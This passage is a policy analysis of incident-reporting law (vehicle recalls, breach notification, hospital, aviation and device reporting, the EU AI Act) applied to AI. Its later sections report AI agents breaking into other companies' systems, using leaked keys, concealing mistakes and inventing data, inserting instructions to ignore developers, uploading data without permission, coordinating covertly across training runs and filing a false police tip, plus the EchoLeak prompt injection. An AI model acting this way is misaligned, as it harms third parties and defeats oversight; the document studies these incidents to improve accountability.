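Recall law requires companies to repair defects as well as report them, so the car studies cannot isolate the effect of disclosure. Studies of data breach notification laws come closer to doing so. California's law took effect in 2003, and by 2018 every state had one. These laws require an organisation that loses control of personal data to tell the people affected and, in some states, a regulator. Those people can then protect themselves, for example by cancelling a card, and companies may invest in security to avoid having to notify them.

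Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, used identity theft complaints made to the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, from 2002 to 2009. They compared the change in each state after its disclosure law took effect with changes in other states at the same time. The laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by an average of 6.1%.

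The complaints did not record how the thieves had obtained the data, so Romanosky and colleagues measured all reported identity theft and assumed that the laws did not affect thefts with other causes, such as a stolen wallet. Rising identity theft could also have skewed the results if it had led states to pass the laws. In a manuscript of the study, the researchers found that states with more identity theft had not acted sooner or faster. They also allowed for population, income, unemployment and other kinds of fraud.

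The estimate depends heavily on the years included. Schneier's *State Data Breach Notification Laws* reported that an early version of the same research found a fall of only 2%. Vaaler and Greenwood's *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* (2023) reproduced a fall of about 5% for the late 2000s, but it disappeared when they extended the data to 2019. They point out that identity theft had by then come to involve larger operations and online markets for stolen identities. Kesari's *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (2024) used a different method over a similarly long period and found lasting effects, which varied with what the law required.

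| Study | Period | Change in reported identity theft |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Romanosky and colleagues, in Schneier | 2002–2007 | 2% fall |
| Romanosky and colleagues | 2002–2009 | 6.1% fall in theft caused by breaches |
| Vaaler and Greenwood | 2005–2010 | About 5% fall |
| Vaaler and Greenwood | 2005–2019 | No significant change |
| Kesari | From 2000 | 3–5% fall from basic notification; about 10% from a duty to notify state regulators |

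Kesari estimated that requiring companies to notify state regulators of data breaches cut reports of identity theft by about 10%, as did extending the law to encrypted data. But reports rose by about 5% in states that made companies disclose breaches they considered low-risk. Kesari compared each state that adopted a rule with a weighted mix of other states where reports had followed a similar path beforehand.

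That last result may have come from people who received a warning, checked their accounts, discovered a theft they would have missed and complained to the FTC, rather than from an increase in victims. It could also mean that people who get too many letters stop reading them. Either way, it is a reason for caution about telling the public of every minor AI failure, and it fits a law that reserves prompt notices for serious events.

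The finding about regulators matters for AI because the frontier AI laws require developers to report to public authorities. The finding does not show that the reports should be secret, since some states publish the breach notices they receive. States that require notice to a regulator may also enforce their laws more vigorously in general, and Kesari's method cannot easily separate the effect of that enforcement from the effect of the notice.

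Researchers disagree even more sharply about whether the laws prevent breaches. Vaaler and Greenwood used a public list of breaches from 2005 to 2019 and found no fall in the number of breaches or records exposed. *Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification* (2024) looked at individual firms and found significantly fewer breaches once the laws applied to them. Those firms were also more likely to appoint executives with IT expertise and to correct weaknesses in their computer controls. This supports the idea that they took security more seriously, although the evidence again comes from comparing firms, not from an experiment.

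A notification law generally protects a state's residents wherever the company is based, so a retailer in a state with no law still had to notify its Californian customers of a breach. If such companies improved their security for everyone, the comparisons between states in both studies would understate the laws' benefit.

Fear of losing customers may motivate companies less than supporters of disclosure assume. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) found no loss of revenue at an American retailer after it disclosed a data breach. Evidence from one retailer isn't conclusive, and its shoppers may have cared more about prices than about data they could no longer get back. Users of a pharmacy's chat assistant might react differently if they learned it had given dangerous advice.

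A breach letter helps most when the recipient can still act on it. The customer who got the wrong advice about two medicines could stop taking them if warned the next day. Once the customer is in hospital, learning the developer's name may help with a claim but can't prevent the injury.

### Whether regulators use the reports

A report achieves little if the regulator does not understand it, as the ignition switch behind General Motors' 2014 recalls shows. In the Chevrolet Cobalt, the Saturn Ion and several other cars, the switch could slip out of the "run" position while the car was moving, which cut the engine and disabled the airbags.

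In 2007 an NHTSA official proposed an investigation into airbags that had failed to inflate in General Motors' Cobalts and Ions, citing 29 complaints, four fatal crashes and 14 field reports. A review panel saw no clear trend and decided against it. NHTSA considered the matter again in 2010 and still did not investigate. It already had a Wisconsin state trooper's report linking the position of the ignition switch to the failure of the airbags in a 2006 crash that killed two teenagers. The company's compensation fund later accepted claims for 124 deaths.

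The company was also to blame. It later admitted to federal prosecutors that it had failed to disclose the defect to NHTSA from the spring of 2012 until February 2014. But the agency had enough information years earlier to ask whether the switch was causing the airbags to fail. Its staff treated the airbags as the problem and did not understand that they depended on the switch.

In June 2015, the Transportation Department's inspector general published an audit of how NHTSA handled defect data. Carmakers were sorting their early warning reports into about two dozen broad categories, although a car has thousands of parts, so reports of one fault could end up under different headings. NHTSA did not follow standard statistical practice when it analysed the data, and it relied mainly on one employee to do the first screening of drivers' complaints. NHTSA accepted all 17 of the inspector general's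 recommendations. A 2023 audit found that the agency still often missed its own deadlines for completing investigations.

None of this measures how many defects the early warning reports have revealed. A direct test would be difficult because all the large carmakers started filing the reports in 2003, so there is no similar group to compare them with. Small manufacturers report much less, but they sell too few cars to show clear trends in accidents.

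The industry argues that collecting more data will not solve the problem. In a May 2023 document for Congress, NHTSA proposed several changes to the reports. One would extend them to cover 15 model years instead of ten. Another would require each company to list the potential safety problems it was evaluating internally, with 21 pieces of information about each. Auto Innovators replied that NHTSA had assumed more data would bring better results without discussing how it analysed the data it already had. The group also warned that more frequent reports could slow the companies' own analysis.

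Carmakers have an interest in this conclusion because they would bear much of the cost. Still, the inspector general's findings support part of it, and NHTSA itself proposed to stop collecting customer complaint totals.

There is a better case for the proposed list of internal evaluations. General Motors' engineers had been looking into the switch and the airbags for years, and NHTSA might have learned from a list of open investigations what it had not learned from its own data. NHTSA considered asking for such information in 2001 but dropped the idea after manufacturers said that it was hard to tell when an investigation begins and that a reporting duty might discourage them from starting one. Auto Innovators says the starting point is still hard to identify, because companies investigate in different ways and a small quality problem can turn into a safety problem during an investigation.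 AI developers could make the same objection. A law could partly address it by tying the duty to a definite step, such as staff reproducing a dangerous failure.

An AI regulator could check a report by testing the model, which is harder to do with a car. But the regulator would need access to the exact version of the model and staff who could design the test. The short description that California requires might not provide enough information to start a test.

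### Why the effects are hard to measure

Comparing car models that have many recalls with models that have none can make recalls look harmful, because the recalled models had more faults to begin with and may well have more accidents. The better studies follow the same models over time, which controls for permanent differences between models but not for a sudden fault that causes both accidents and a recall in the same year.

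The number of recalls is also a doubtful measure of safety because it depends on decisions as well as defects. Astvansh, Wang and Wei (2022), in *The Effects of the News Media on a Firm's Voluntary Product Recalls*, found that press coverage affected voluntary recalls for serious faults but had no such effect on involuntary ones. A company could therefore recall more cars without having built worse ones.

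Reporting rules also change the counts. Suppose, with invented figures, that companies have 100 data breaches a year and the public hears about 40 of them. A new law then halves the number of breaches to 50, but the public now hears about 80% of them. The public count is still 40, so a researcher who relied on it would conclude that the law had done nothing.

This may have affected Vaaler and Greenwood's result. They allowed for nationwide changes in reporting from year to year, but that does not correct for a rise in reporting in one state that begins when its law takes effect. They repeated the analysis without the breach records that came from state attorneys general and still found no fall. But journalists can also learn of breaches from letters to customers, so some of the problem may remain.

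The same problem arises with automated driving. Since June 2025, NHTSA has required fewer reports of minor crashes, so a fall in reported crashes after that date would not by itself show that the cars had become safer.

Finally, the car studies all compare larger recalls with smaller ones, or voluntary recalls with mandated ones, under the same American law. None compares a country that has a recall law with an otherwise similar one that does not. The studies can therefore show that recalls are useful, but not how many recalls carmakers would have made without a legal duty.

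### What carries over to AI

A recall can reach a much larger share of a hosted AI model's users than of car owners. Suppose a fault would injure 100 people if nobody repaired it, and that everyone is equally exposed. About 48 of those injuries would still happen at the completion rate NHTSA gave for 2021, about 27 at the rate it gave for 2018, and one at the 99% that Tesla achieved with its online update to Autopilot. An update can also take effect within days, while owners of recalled cars may wait months for a letter and a part.

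A garage can replace a faulty switch with a sound one, but retraining a model to give better warnings about medicines may improve some answers and make others worse. The developer has to test the new version before anyone can count the repair as complete. Open-weight models are more like older cars, because the developer cannot update copies that people have already downloaded.

Easy updates also weaken one argument for disclosure. A carmaker has to tell owners about a fault so that they bring the car in, but a developer can fix a hosted model without telling anyone. The evidence that recalls prevent accidents therefore supports a duty to fix faulty models more strongly than a duty to announce the fix. The case for requiring an announcement is that it would warn people who have already acted on a bad answer, alert competitors whose models have the same fault, and push developers to make fixes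 they would otherwise delay or never make.

There is little experience of AI incident reporting from which to measure its effect on safety. California's duty began only in January 2026, and its reports are confidential. China has required providers of generative AI to report illegal content since August 2023, according to Wei and Heim, but that duty is not aimed at finding safety faults. Wei and Heim add that the public incident databases often lack the information needed to learn about safety, and that methods for investigating AI incidents are still immature. They contrast those databases with an American database of dam failures, which draws on federal programmes, engineers and professional organisations.

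The evidence from 2026 is only anecdotal. After researchers published what they had found on DseWiki, volunteers discovered similar traces on other sites, so public detail helped outsiders find more incidents. Private knowledge may have been less useful. If OpenAI's staff discovered the agents on the wiki in June, as the researchers inferred, that did not prevent other agents from breaking into Hugging Face in July.

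Researchers will not be able to study the American AI laws the way they studied breach notification. The laws in California, New York and Illinois apply to the same few frontier developers, which mostly offer the same models nationwide, so no state can serve as a comparison for another. Testing the models would be more informative. After a developer reported that its model omitted warnings about medicines, researchers could put the same questions to every competing model at regular intervals. If those models improved faster on medicines than on comparable subjects nobody had reported, that would be fairly good evidence that competitors had learned from the report.

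## Whether companies report less when they will be named

Competitors can learn from a report only if the developer files it and describes the failure honestly. Supporters of confidential reporting predict that developers that expect publicity will report fewer events, or report the same events but leave out embarrassing details. Omitted details are harder to detect than missing reports, because counting the reports does not reveal them.

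Wei and Heim cite research showing that individuals often stay silent because they fear reprisals or damage to their reputation. That fear persists even in anonymous systems. But they found little research on whether anonymity matters when the law requires a company to report. The best comparisons come from hospitals and aviation, and most of them don't separate the fears of staff from those of the organisation.

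### Hospitals

A survey by Weissman and colleagues, published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2005, came close to a direct comparison. They questioned the leaders of 203 hospitals in six American states. Two states required hospitals to report serious incidents and made the reports public, two required reports but did not disclose them, and two had no mandatory system. Of the leaders, 69% thought a mandatory system without confidentiality would discourage staff from reporting incidents even inside the hospital, and 79% thought it would encourage lawsuits.

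Hospital leaders in states that already had public disclosure were less opposed to it. Of these leaders, 22% were willing to release the hospital's name, compared with 4–6% elsewhere. More than 90% of all leaders said their hospital would tell the state about an incident that caused serious injury, but far fewer said it would report a moderate or minor one. These are opinions from people with an interest in confidentiality, and the survey did not measure how many incidents their hospitals reported.

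A 2012 study by the inspector general of the US health department used Medicare patients' medical records to measure how many harmful events hospitals reported. Hospitals had reported only 1% of the events in the records, although state rules required them to report about 12%. Most of the events they should have reported but didn't were also missing from their own incident systems. The inspector general concluded that hospitals had mostly failed to identify the events rather than concealed them. Fear may still have played a part, since a nurse who is afraid of blame may not tell the hospital, but keeping the hospital's name out of the newspapers would not by itself solve that problem.

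### Aviation

The largest change in reporting rates came in Denmark. Air traffic controllers there could face punishment for mistakes they reported, and they reported few. A 2001 law made reporting compulsory and confidential, and protected anyone who reported within 72 hours, except after an accident, sabotage or substance abuse. The following year, controllers filed about 980 reports, up from about 15 the year before. Reports of aircraft passing too close to each other rose from about 15 to between 40 and 50.

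That smaller increase is the better measure of how many serious events had gone unreported, because most of the other new reports concerned less serious problems. The law changed several things at once, so nobody can say how much of the increase came from confidentiality rather than from immunity or the new duty. It also protected individual controllers, whose own careers were at risk.

American data on bird strikes provide a more direct test of how publicity affects organisations. Airlines, airports and pilots report these collisions to the FAA, mostly voluntarily. In March 2009, two months after a collision with geese forced an airliner to land on the Hudson River, the agency proposed to keep the data secret. It argued that airports and airlines would report less if the public could compare them. After objections, it released the whole database in April, including the names of airlines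 and airports.

Reports rose instead of falling as predicted, from about 7,500 in 2008 to more than 11,000 in 2013, and Wei and Heim cite an estimate that the agency's systems were receiving reports of 91% of strikes on commercial aircraft. The Hudson landing probably explains some of the increase, because it made people in aviation take birds more seriously. Bird strikes are also seldom the airline's fault, so the data show only that a company will report under its own name when the report doesn't make it look careless. A developer would look careless if it reported that its agents had broken into another company.

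### Cruise's missing detail

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise had to report the crash under NHTSA's Standing General Order, and its first reports left out the dragging.

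In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a civil penalty of $1.5 million. It also agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine for submitting a false report, and paid California's utilities regulator $112,500. Cruise lost more money when California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended its driverless permits three weeks after the crash, partly because the department believed Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

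Keeping the company's name secret could not have prevented this, because firefighters had freed the woman on a city street and the press already knew whose car it was. Cruise could also have asked NHTSA to withhold the written account of the crash from publication. Yet publicity seems to have affected what the company wrote, though not its decision to file a report. A law firm that Cruise hired found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators the next day, and that its leaders were preoccupied with correcting press reports that blamed Cruise for the collision. Fear of a lawsuit or of losing the permits may also have contributed.

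### Tesla's late reports

In August 2025 NHTSA began investigating why Tesla had reported many crashes several months or more after they happened. Tesla should have filed most of these reports within one or five days of learning about the crash. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection and said it had fixed it.

Fear of being named does not explain this delay well. NHTSA also published Tesla's name beside the crashes the company reported on time, and a company that wanted to hide the others would be unlikely to report them later. Tesla may have delayed because of concerns about liability, but NHTSA gave no evidence of this in its announcement. Weak enforcement is a better explanation, because NHTSA depended on Tesla to tell it about many of these crashes and could recognise a late report only when it arrived.

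### Medical device reports that the public could not see

With medical devices, the regulator itself kept reports from the public. From the late 1990s, the FDA let some manufacturers summarise well-known problems periodically instead of reporting each event, and it kept these "alternative summary reports" out of its public database. In March 2019 Kaiser Health News revealed that they covered at least 1.1 million incidents since 2016. For surgical staplers, the public database contained 84 reports for 2016, while the summaries listed nearly 10,000 malfunctions. The FDA ended the programme that year and released the old data, which covered about 5.7 million incidents.

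The gap arose because the companies were following a procedure that the FDA had approved to save work, not because they feared publicity or lawsuits. The FDA knew about the malfunctions, but a surgeon who consulted the public database would have thought they were rare.

Device makers also report in large numbers when their names are public. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that manufacturers submit 90% of the reports in the FDA's central database, because the law requires them to. A 2025 *BMJ* study by Everhart and colleagues examined more than four million device reports and found that manufacturers had filed only 71% of them within the 30-day limit. Three manufacturers accounted for more than half of the late reports. Since the database names every manufacturer, this concentration suggests that differences between companies, and the FDA's tolerance of lateness, matter more than naming does.

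Vague rules also let companies say less. Wei and Heim describe carmakers that took advantage of unclear demands for documents about defects. Even in private communication with NHTSA, these companies gave confusing answers and denied that faults affected safety. One later recalled its vehicles for the problems NHTSA had identified.

### How OpenAI classified the wiki episode

In its statement of 5 September, published in full in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said it had historically treated misalignment "largely as a research question" and described it in publications such as system cards, the technical documents that accompany new models. It regarded the DseWiki episode as similar to cases it had already shared, but followed a "traditional security incident response playbook" for the Hugging Face breach. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki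 incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* says the DseWiki episode looked to OpenAI "like a research finding", but OpenAI did not use those words.

The statement therefore confirms the distinction, though not the phrase itself. It also shows that a company can report an event in general terms but omit what the people affected need. OpenAI said it had already published early signs of agents using the internet in unintended ways, but DseWiki's moderator could not have used a general remark about agents to identify the company whose agents were filling the site.

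Nolan gives an explanation less favorable to OpenAI. Unnamed employees who knew about the episode told Reuters that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured employees, which does not fully address the accusation about executives. If the employees are right, OpenAI delayed the disclosure because it feared publicity while it was still dealing with criticism over Hugging Face.

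According to Nolan, OpenAI limited the outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach to roughly the week of the breach and gave the investigators only a few days in its offices. In *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, Mowshowitz (2026) adds that the company kept the wiki episode out of the review, and argues that developers should no longer decide whether to disclose such events. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that outside groups have to stay on good terms with the developer because it controls their access.

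### The six incidents in September

On 16 September OpenAI published a voluntary procedure for disclosing misalignment, together with six reports. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe these cases:

- A model added instructions to its own working notes, including directions to ignore the developer's messages. OpenAI found 27 affected summaries.
- During training, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to conceal mistakes and invent missing data.
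- A model searched public code for leaked access keys, then made up company earnings when it could not find the real figures.
- Models uploaded data and an image to public file-hosting services without asking the user.
- Models in supposedly separate training runs used an internal software store as a message board.
- Agents put a workbook on public hosting services so that other agents could fetch it, although their instructions allowed only local files.

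*“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model in the third case also found and used an exposed key. All six cases involved unreleased models or training runs, so current laws might not have required OpenAI to report any of them. The earliest case dated from the previous October, but OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes the behaviour as observed in the last six months. Both can be true if OpenAI discovered some of the behaviour long after it occurred.

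Under the procedure, any employee can flag a suspected case for review by safety and alignment staff. OpenAI aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. Larger investigations take longer, and Fried and Sabin report that this slower track will generally apply to complex cases involving third parties. Outsiders whose systems OpenAI's agents have affected may therefore wait longest for a public report, although the company can issue an initial notice earlier. If colleagues decide against disclosure, employees can appeal to senior leaders, but an appeal would help little if those leaders opposed disclosure themselves.

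### Anthropic's reviews and the false police tip

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July, says that the company began reviewing its own records in response to its competitor OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face. Anthropic found that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations.

Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed others in which models had internet access. The company found those in August while preparing material for METR, and discovered a fourth incident, from January, among them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that it then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further case of similar or worse severity. As with the hospitals, some of the missing reports concerned events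 that the organisation had not noticed, and a promise of confidentiality would not have helped Anthropic report those.

On 9 October, Anthropic described less serious cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Models had exploited a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form, reached restricted data and evaded limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic named itself but not the affected organisations, partly because they had asked it not to and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It acknowledged that it gave less detail for the same reasons. These are good reasons to protect a victim's identity, but withholding names and details makes it harder to check Anthropic's judgement that the impact was minimal.

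One organisation made its own case public. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, 81 days later, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police had not known about the tip until then. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they then found it in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them. The delay did no known damage, but an investigator could have spent those weeks following a convincing false lead.

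### Whether publicity made the companies more candid

The order of events supports the view that exposure leads to more disclosure. OpenAI's announcement in July prompted Anthropic's review, and OpenAI introduced its new procedure less than two weeks after the DseWiki revelations in September. Both companies then published cases that outsiders had apparently not found. This is the opposite of what the argument for confidentiality predicts, at least for companies already under scrutiny. Another disclosure would do them less harm than before, and they risked more if a journalist found the next incident first.

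But a rise in the number of disclosures does not show that they are complete. The best available check is California's allegation that OpenAI told the state about more than 80 losses of control but told the public about only 27. If the two figures count the same kind of event, the public heard about roughly a third. OpenAI also chose to leave out of its statement on the wiki episode when it had learned of the agents, the fact most likely to embarrass it.

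The difference between those two figures gives some support to confidential reporting, since OpenAI told the state more than it told the public. However, the state was already investigating and could demand answers. OpenAI had refused to answer two members of Congress who asked about similar cases. The state's legal power may therefore explain the fuller disclosure better than confidentiality does.

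### Penalties, rewards and protection

A fine encourages reporting only if the company thinks somebody will discover its silence. Suppose a developer expects to lose $20 million in business if it reports an incident, and sees a 20% chance that the facts will emerge anyway. If they do, it loses the same $20 million and pays a fine. With a fine of $1 million, California's maximum per violation, silence costs $4.2 million on average, compared with $20 million for reporting. The fine would have to exceed $80 million to make reporting cheaper. With a $1 million fine, the chance of discovery would have to exceed 95%.

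Whistleblowers can raise that chance. In 2021 NHTSA paid more than $24 million to a former Hyundai engineer whose information had helped the agency penalise Hyundai and Kia for late recalls and inaccurate reports. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report dangers or violations to the state, a federal authority or their superiors. It offers no reward and does not protect all the staff who might see an agent misbehaving. A broader provision would help most in cases like DseWiki, where employees reportedly had information that the public lacked.

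Credit for early reports has worked with companies as well as pilots. The US Environmental Protection Agency can waive the punitive part of a fine if a company finds a violation through its own audits, reports it within 21 days and corrects it. Short and Toffel (2008) found in *Coerced Confessions* that facilities were more likely to report themselves if they had recently faced enforcement or if the agency offered them immunity. Leniency therefore seems to complement inspections rather than replace them. An AI regulator could reduce the penalty if a developer reported an incident within days and also told the people affected.

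Limits on using reports in court address the fear of lawsuits, but that fear may be exaggerated. The University of Michigan's health system began telling patients about its errors and offering compensation where it was at fault. Kachalia and colleagues reported in 2010 that new lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75 a month per 100,000 patient visits. Disclosure alone does not explain the fall, because malpractice claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan and the offers of money must have discouraged some suits. Still, admitting errors did not bring the surge in lawsuits that hospital leaders had expected from public reporting.

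If lawmakers want to protect reports anyway, they could limit the protection to facts the company disclosed on time and leave its original logs available to the injured person. Cruise would then have had a reason to mention the dragging, because the protection would not have covered facts it left out.

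## Who should report when a product is built on another company's model

Cruise and OpenAI had to decide what to disclose about systems they built and ran themselves. When a product is built on another company's model, either company may not realise it has anything to report, or assume that somebody else will report it. Carmakers buy many of their parts, which can cause the same confusion, so vehicle recall law specifies who must report a faulty part.

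### Faulty parts in vehicles

A carmaker is responsible for any safety defect in its new cars, even if another company made the faulty part. If only one carmaker uses the part, NHTSA accepts a report from either that carmaker or the supplier. If several do, the supplier must report the part and each carmaker must report its own vehicles.

The carmaker's report must give the name, address and telephone number of the part's manufacturer. If the carmaker doesn't know who that is, it must name the company that sold it the part. The supplier must give the same details for every manufacturer that buys the part for new vehicles or equipment. NHTSA can then check the supplier's list against the reports it has received to see which carmakers have not filed. Under a similar AI rule, the developer in the invented pharmacy case would have to give the regulator a list of its 340 business customers. A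 software firm that reported a fault in its chat assistant would have to name the developer.

NHTSA has also considered parts inside other parts. In 1983 the engine maker Cummins asked whether it would have to report a defective fan in one of its engines if the fan's manufacturer refused to. NHTSA said yes. A report from either company would count for both, but if neither reported, both could face penalties. The makers of the vehicles would have to report as well. A model that a software firm has fine-tuned, meaning trained further on the firm's own data, is in much the same position as the engine, because it contains one company's product and becomes part of another's.

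Passing a complaint to another company does not fulfil the duty to report. NHTSA's *FMVSR Interpretation* (1971) concerns trucks that two manufacturers build in stages. One learns of faulty brakes and tells the other, which promises to report the defect and then doesn't. Both are in violation until one files, and NHTSA refuses to settle disputes over which one should. This rule is hard on the company that passed on the warning, but it gives that company a reason to check that its partner has filed.

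### Takata's airbags

Takata made inflators, the devices that fill an airbag with gas in a crash. Some burst and threw metal fragments at the people in the car. According to NHTSA, the recalls grew to cover about 67 million airbags in vehicles from 19 manufacturers. Claims Journal (2024) reported that NHTSA had confirmed a 28th U.S. death, a driver who died in Alabama six years earlier.

Takata's *Defect Information Report* (2015) on its driver-side inflators shows what a supplier's report can add. It lists five carmakers and about 17.6 million inflators, of which earlier recalls had covered about 9.7 million. It also gives a history that no single carmaker could have written. An inflator burst in a BMW in Switzerland in 2003, and Takata blamed excess propellant. Another burst in a Honda in Alabama in 2004, and Takata tentatively blamed a bad seal or excess propellant. In 2008, after a further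 rupture, Takata recommended a recall to Honda. The chronology mentions no recall of these inflators by the other four carmakers before June 2014, when they agreed to NHTSA's request to replace some of them in a few humid places.

Each explanation may have seemed reasonable at the time, but together they made the ruptures look like separate manufacturing mistakes. By 2015 Takata had tentatively concluded that years of heat and humidity could degrade the propellant and that the inflator's design affected the risk.

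Testing had not settled the matter either. Takata estimated that one type of inflator had burst 59 times in about 258,500 deployments, or once in roughly 4,400. It tested 174 returned inflators of that type and none burst. At the estimated rate, that many tests would probably produce no bursts, so the result was weak evidence that the inflators were safe. Likewise, a developer that receives a complaint about a rare fault and fails to reproduce it in a few dozen attempts has learned little about whether the fault exists.

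Recalls could begin quickly once Takata decided to report. According to a chronology published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2015), Takata acknowledged six ruptures on 5 April 2013 and filed a report on certain passenger-side inflators on 11 April. Mazda then began a recall. But a supplier can withhold what it knows. In NHTSA's *Consent Order* of November 2015, Takata admitted that it had missed the five-day deadline for reporting some information potentially relevant to at least one of the defects. NHTSA also found signs that some test reports contained "selective, incomplete, or inaccurate data". The penalty was $200 million. Takata had to pay $70 million outright, and the rest depended on its later conduct.

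Separate reporting duties for carmakers give the regulator another source of information if the supplier is late or misleading, but they don't ensure that repairs happen in a sensible order. NHTSA's *Coordinated Remedy Order With Annex A; Coordinated Remedy Program Proceeding* (2015) found that the danger went beyond what ordinary recall procedures could handle, and the agency began to set priorities across the industry. Even so, none of the 12 manufacturers with vehicles in the most urgent groups met the target of repairing them all by the end of 2017. A developer could replace a hosted model much faster, but each product maker would still have to test the new version in its own product. If many products shared a fault, a regulator might need to require that medical products be fixed first.

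### Medical devices

Hospitals are often the first to know that a medical device has hurt someone, so American law requires them to report it. A hospital has ten working days to report a death to both the FDA and the manufacturer. It reports a serious injury to the manufacturer, or to the FDA if it doesn't know who the manufacturer is. The manufacturer normally has 30 calendar days to report either event to the FDA, but only five working days if it must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. It must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a repeat would be likely to cause death or serious injury. Nursing homes and many outpatient facilities have the same duties as hospitals, but doctors' offices do not.

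Under this system, the hospital does not have to diagnose the fault. A similar rule for AI would let the pharmacy report that a customer fell ill after using its chat assistant and leave the software firm to find out why.

Most medical devices also carry a unique device identifier. One part of the code identifies the company and the model, and the other can give the batch, serial number or date of manufacture. For stand-alone software, the code includes the version number, which the program must display at startup or in a menu. Reports to the FDA have a field for the identifier, and anyone can look up the product in a public database.

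Under device law, the identifier covers the finished product but not the model inside it. If a software firm's supplier updated the model without telling anyone, the identifier could stay the same while the product's behaviour changed. Device law also puts the reporting duty on the manufacturer of the finished device, and a company that supplies only a general component usually has no such duty. Vehicle law is better suited to a foundation model that many products share, because it requires the supplier to report as well.

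### Duties along the chain in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act gives different duties to different companies in the model supply chain. In *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, Teichmann (2026) argues that these duties should depend on control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. For example, the developer controls the training, while a hospital using the model controls whether a doctor checks the output.

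The required information mostly passes down this chain, from the developer to product makers. Article 53 requires the developer to give companies that build on its model documentation about the model's capabilities and limitations. This covers the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, release date and licence, how to integrate it, and what kinds of data went into it. The developer must keep the documentation up to date, so a company could argue that a serious new fault belongs there as a limitation. But the required list does not mention incidents, and Article 53 does not require product makers to report failures to the developer. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from this documentation duty unless the model has systemic risk.

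For high-risk systems, Article 25 also requires the provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. They could use this agreement to require each other to report faults promptly.

Article 25 also makes a company the provider of a high-risk system if the company puts its own name on one already on the market, substantially modifies one, or puts another system to a high-risk use. In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg give the example of a personnel department that uses ChatGPT to assess a few job applicants. In their view, the employer immediately becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if a person checks the results. The original provider is then no longer responsible for that particular system but normally has to cooperate with the new provider.

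The rules are less clear when a company fine-tunes a general-purpose model. Recital 109 limits the company's duties to the modification. The Commission proposed that these duties begin when the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original, which makes the company the provider of a new model. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines kept this threshold as an indication rather than a strict rule.

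Few modifications come close to the threshold. Suppose a developer trained a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens (short pieces of text). Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so this required about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, and the threshold would be a third of that, 2.1 × 10²⁴. A software firm that fine-tuned the whole model on 100 million tokens of medical text would use about 4.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, or one fifty-thousandth of the threshold.

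Hacker and Holweg object that a small amount of fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour drastically and unexpectedly. They would keep the numerical test but add "consequence scanning", in which the modifier works through what could go wrong. A modifier that found major risks would become a provider, however little computation it had used. They would not normally count changing a model's instructions or connecting it to a collection of documents as a substantial modification. The weakness of the scan is that the modifier carries it out and has an incentive not to find problems, because finding them would give it more duties.

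The threshold makes little difference to a firm that sells a finished product, because the firm is already the provider of that system. It matters more for a firm that sells a lightly fine-tuned medical model to fifty product makers. Under the Commission's test, that firm may not have to give them any of the documentation described in Article 53, and the original developer can't describe changes it didn't make. Hacker and Holweg also propose a database of models and their modifications, which a regulator could use to find every product that contained a particular model. Device identifiers alone do not show which model a product contains.

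### Telling which model caused a harm

A report has to identify the exact model, and the product's name may not be enough. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, filters diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, according to *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026). An incident report that named only Fable 5 could blame the wrong model. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that reports give the exact version of both the model and the system around it, so that investigators can group failures with the same source and try to reproduce them.

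They also want developers and deployers to keep records of changes. In April 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model excessively flattering. The cause was not obvious even to OpenAI, which thought that several changes that had each looked beneficial might have combined to create the problem. An outside investigator with only a version number would have had little chance of finding the cause.

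The most useful evidence is usually the activity log, a record of everything that went into and came out of the system. Ezell and colleagues would include the user's request, the developer's instructions, any web pages the model read, its written reasoning, its actions and the time of each step. For an agent, they would also record which tools it used, how it got access to them and what errors occurred. In the EchoLeak flaw, for example, an email containing hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal private information. Public notices described the flaw, but investigators would need the email, the intermediate steps and the output to work out why Copilot followed the instructions. The written reasoning can help, though it does not always reflect how a model reached its answer.

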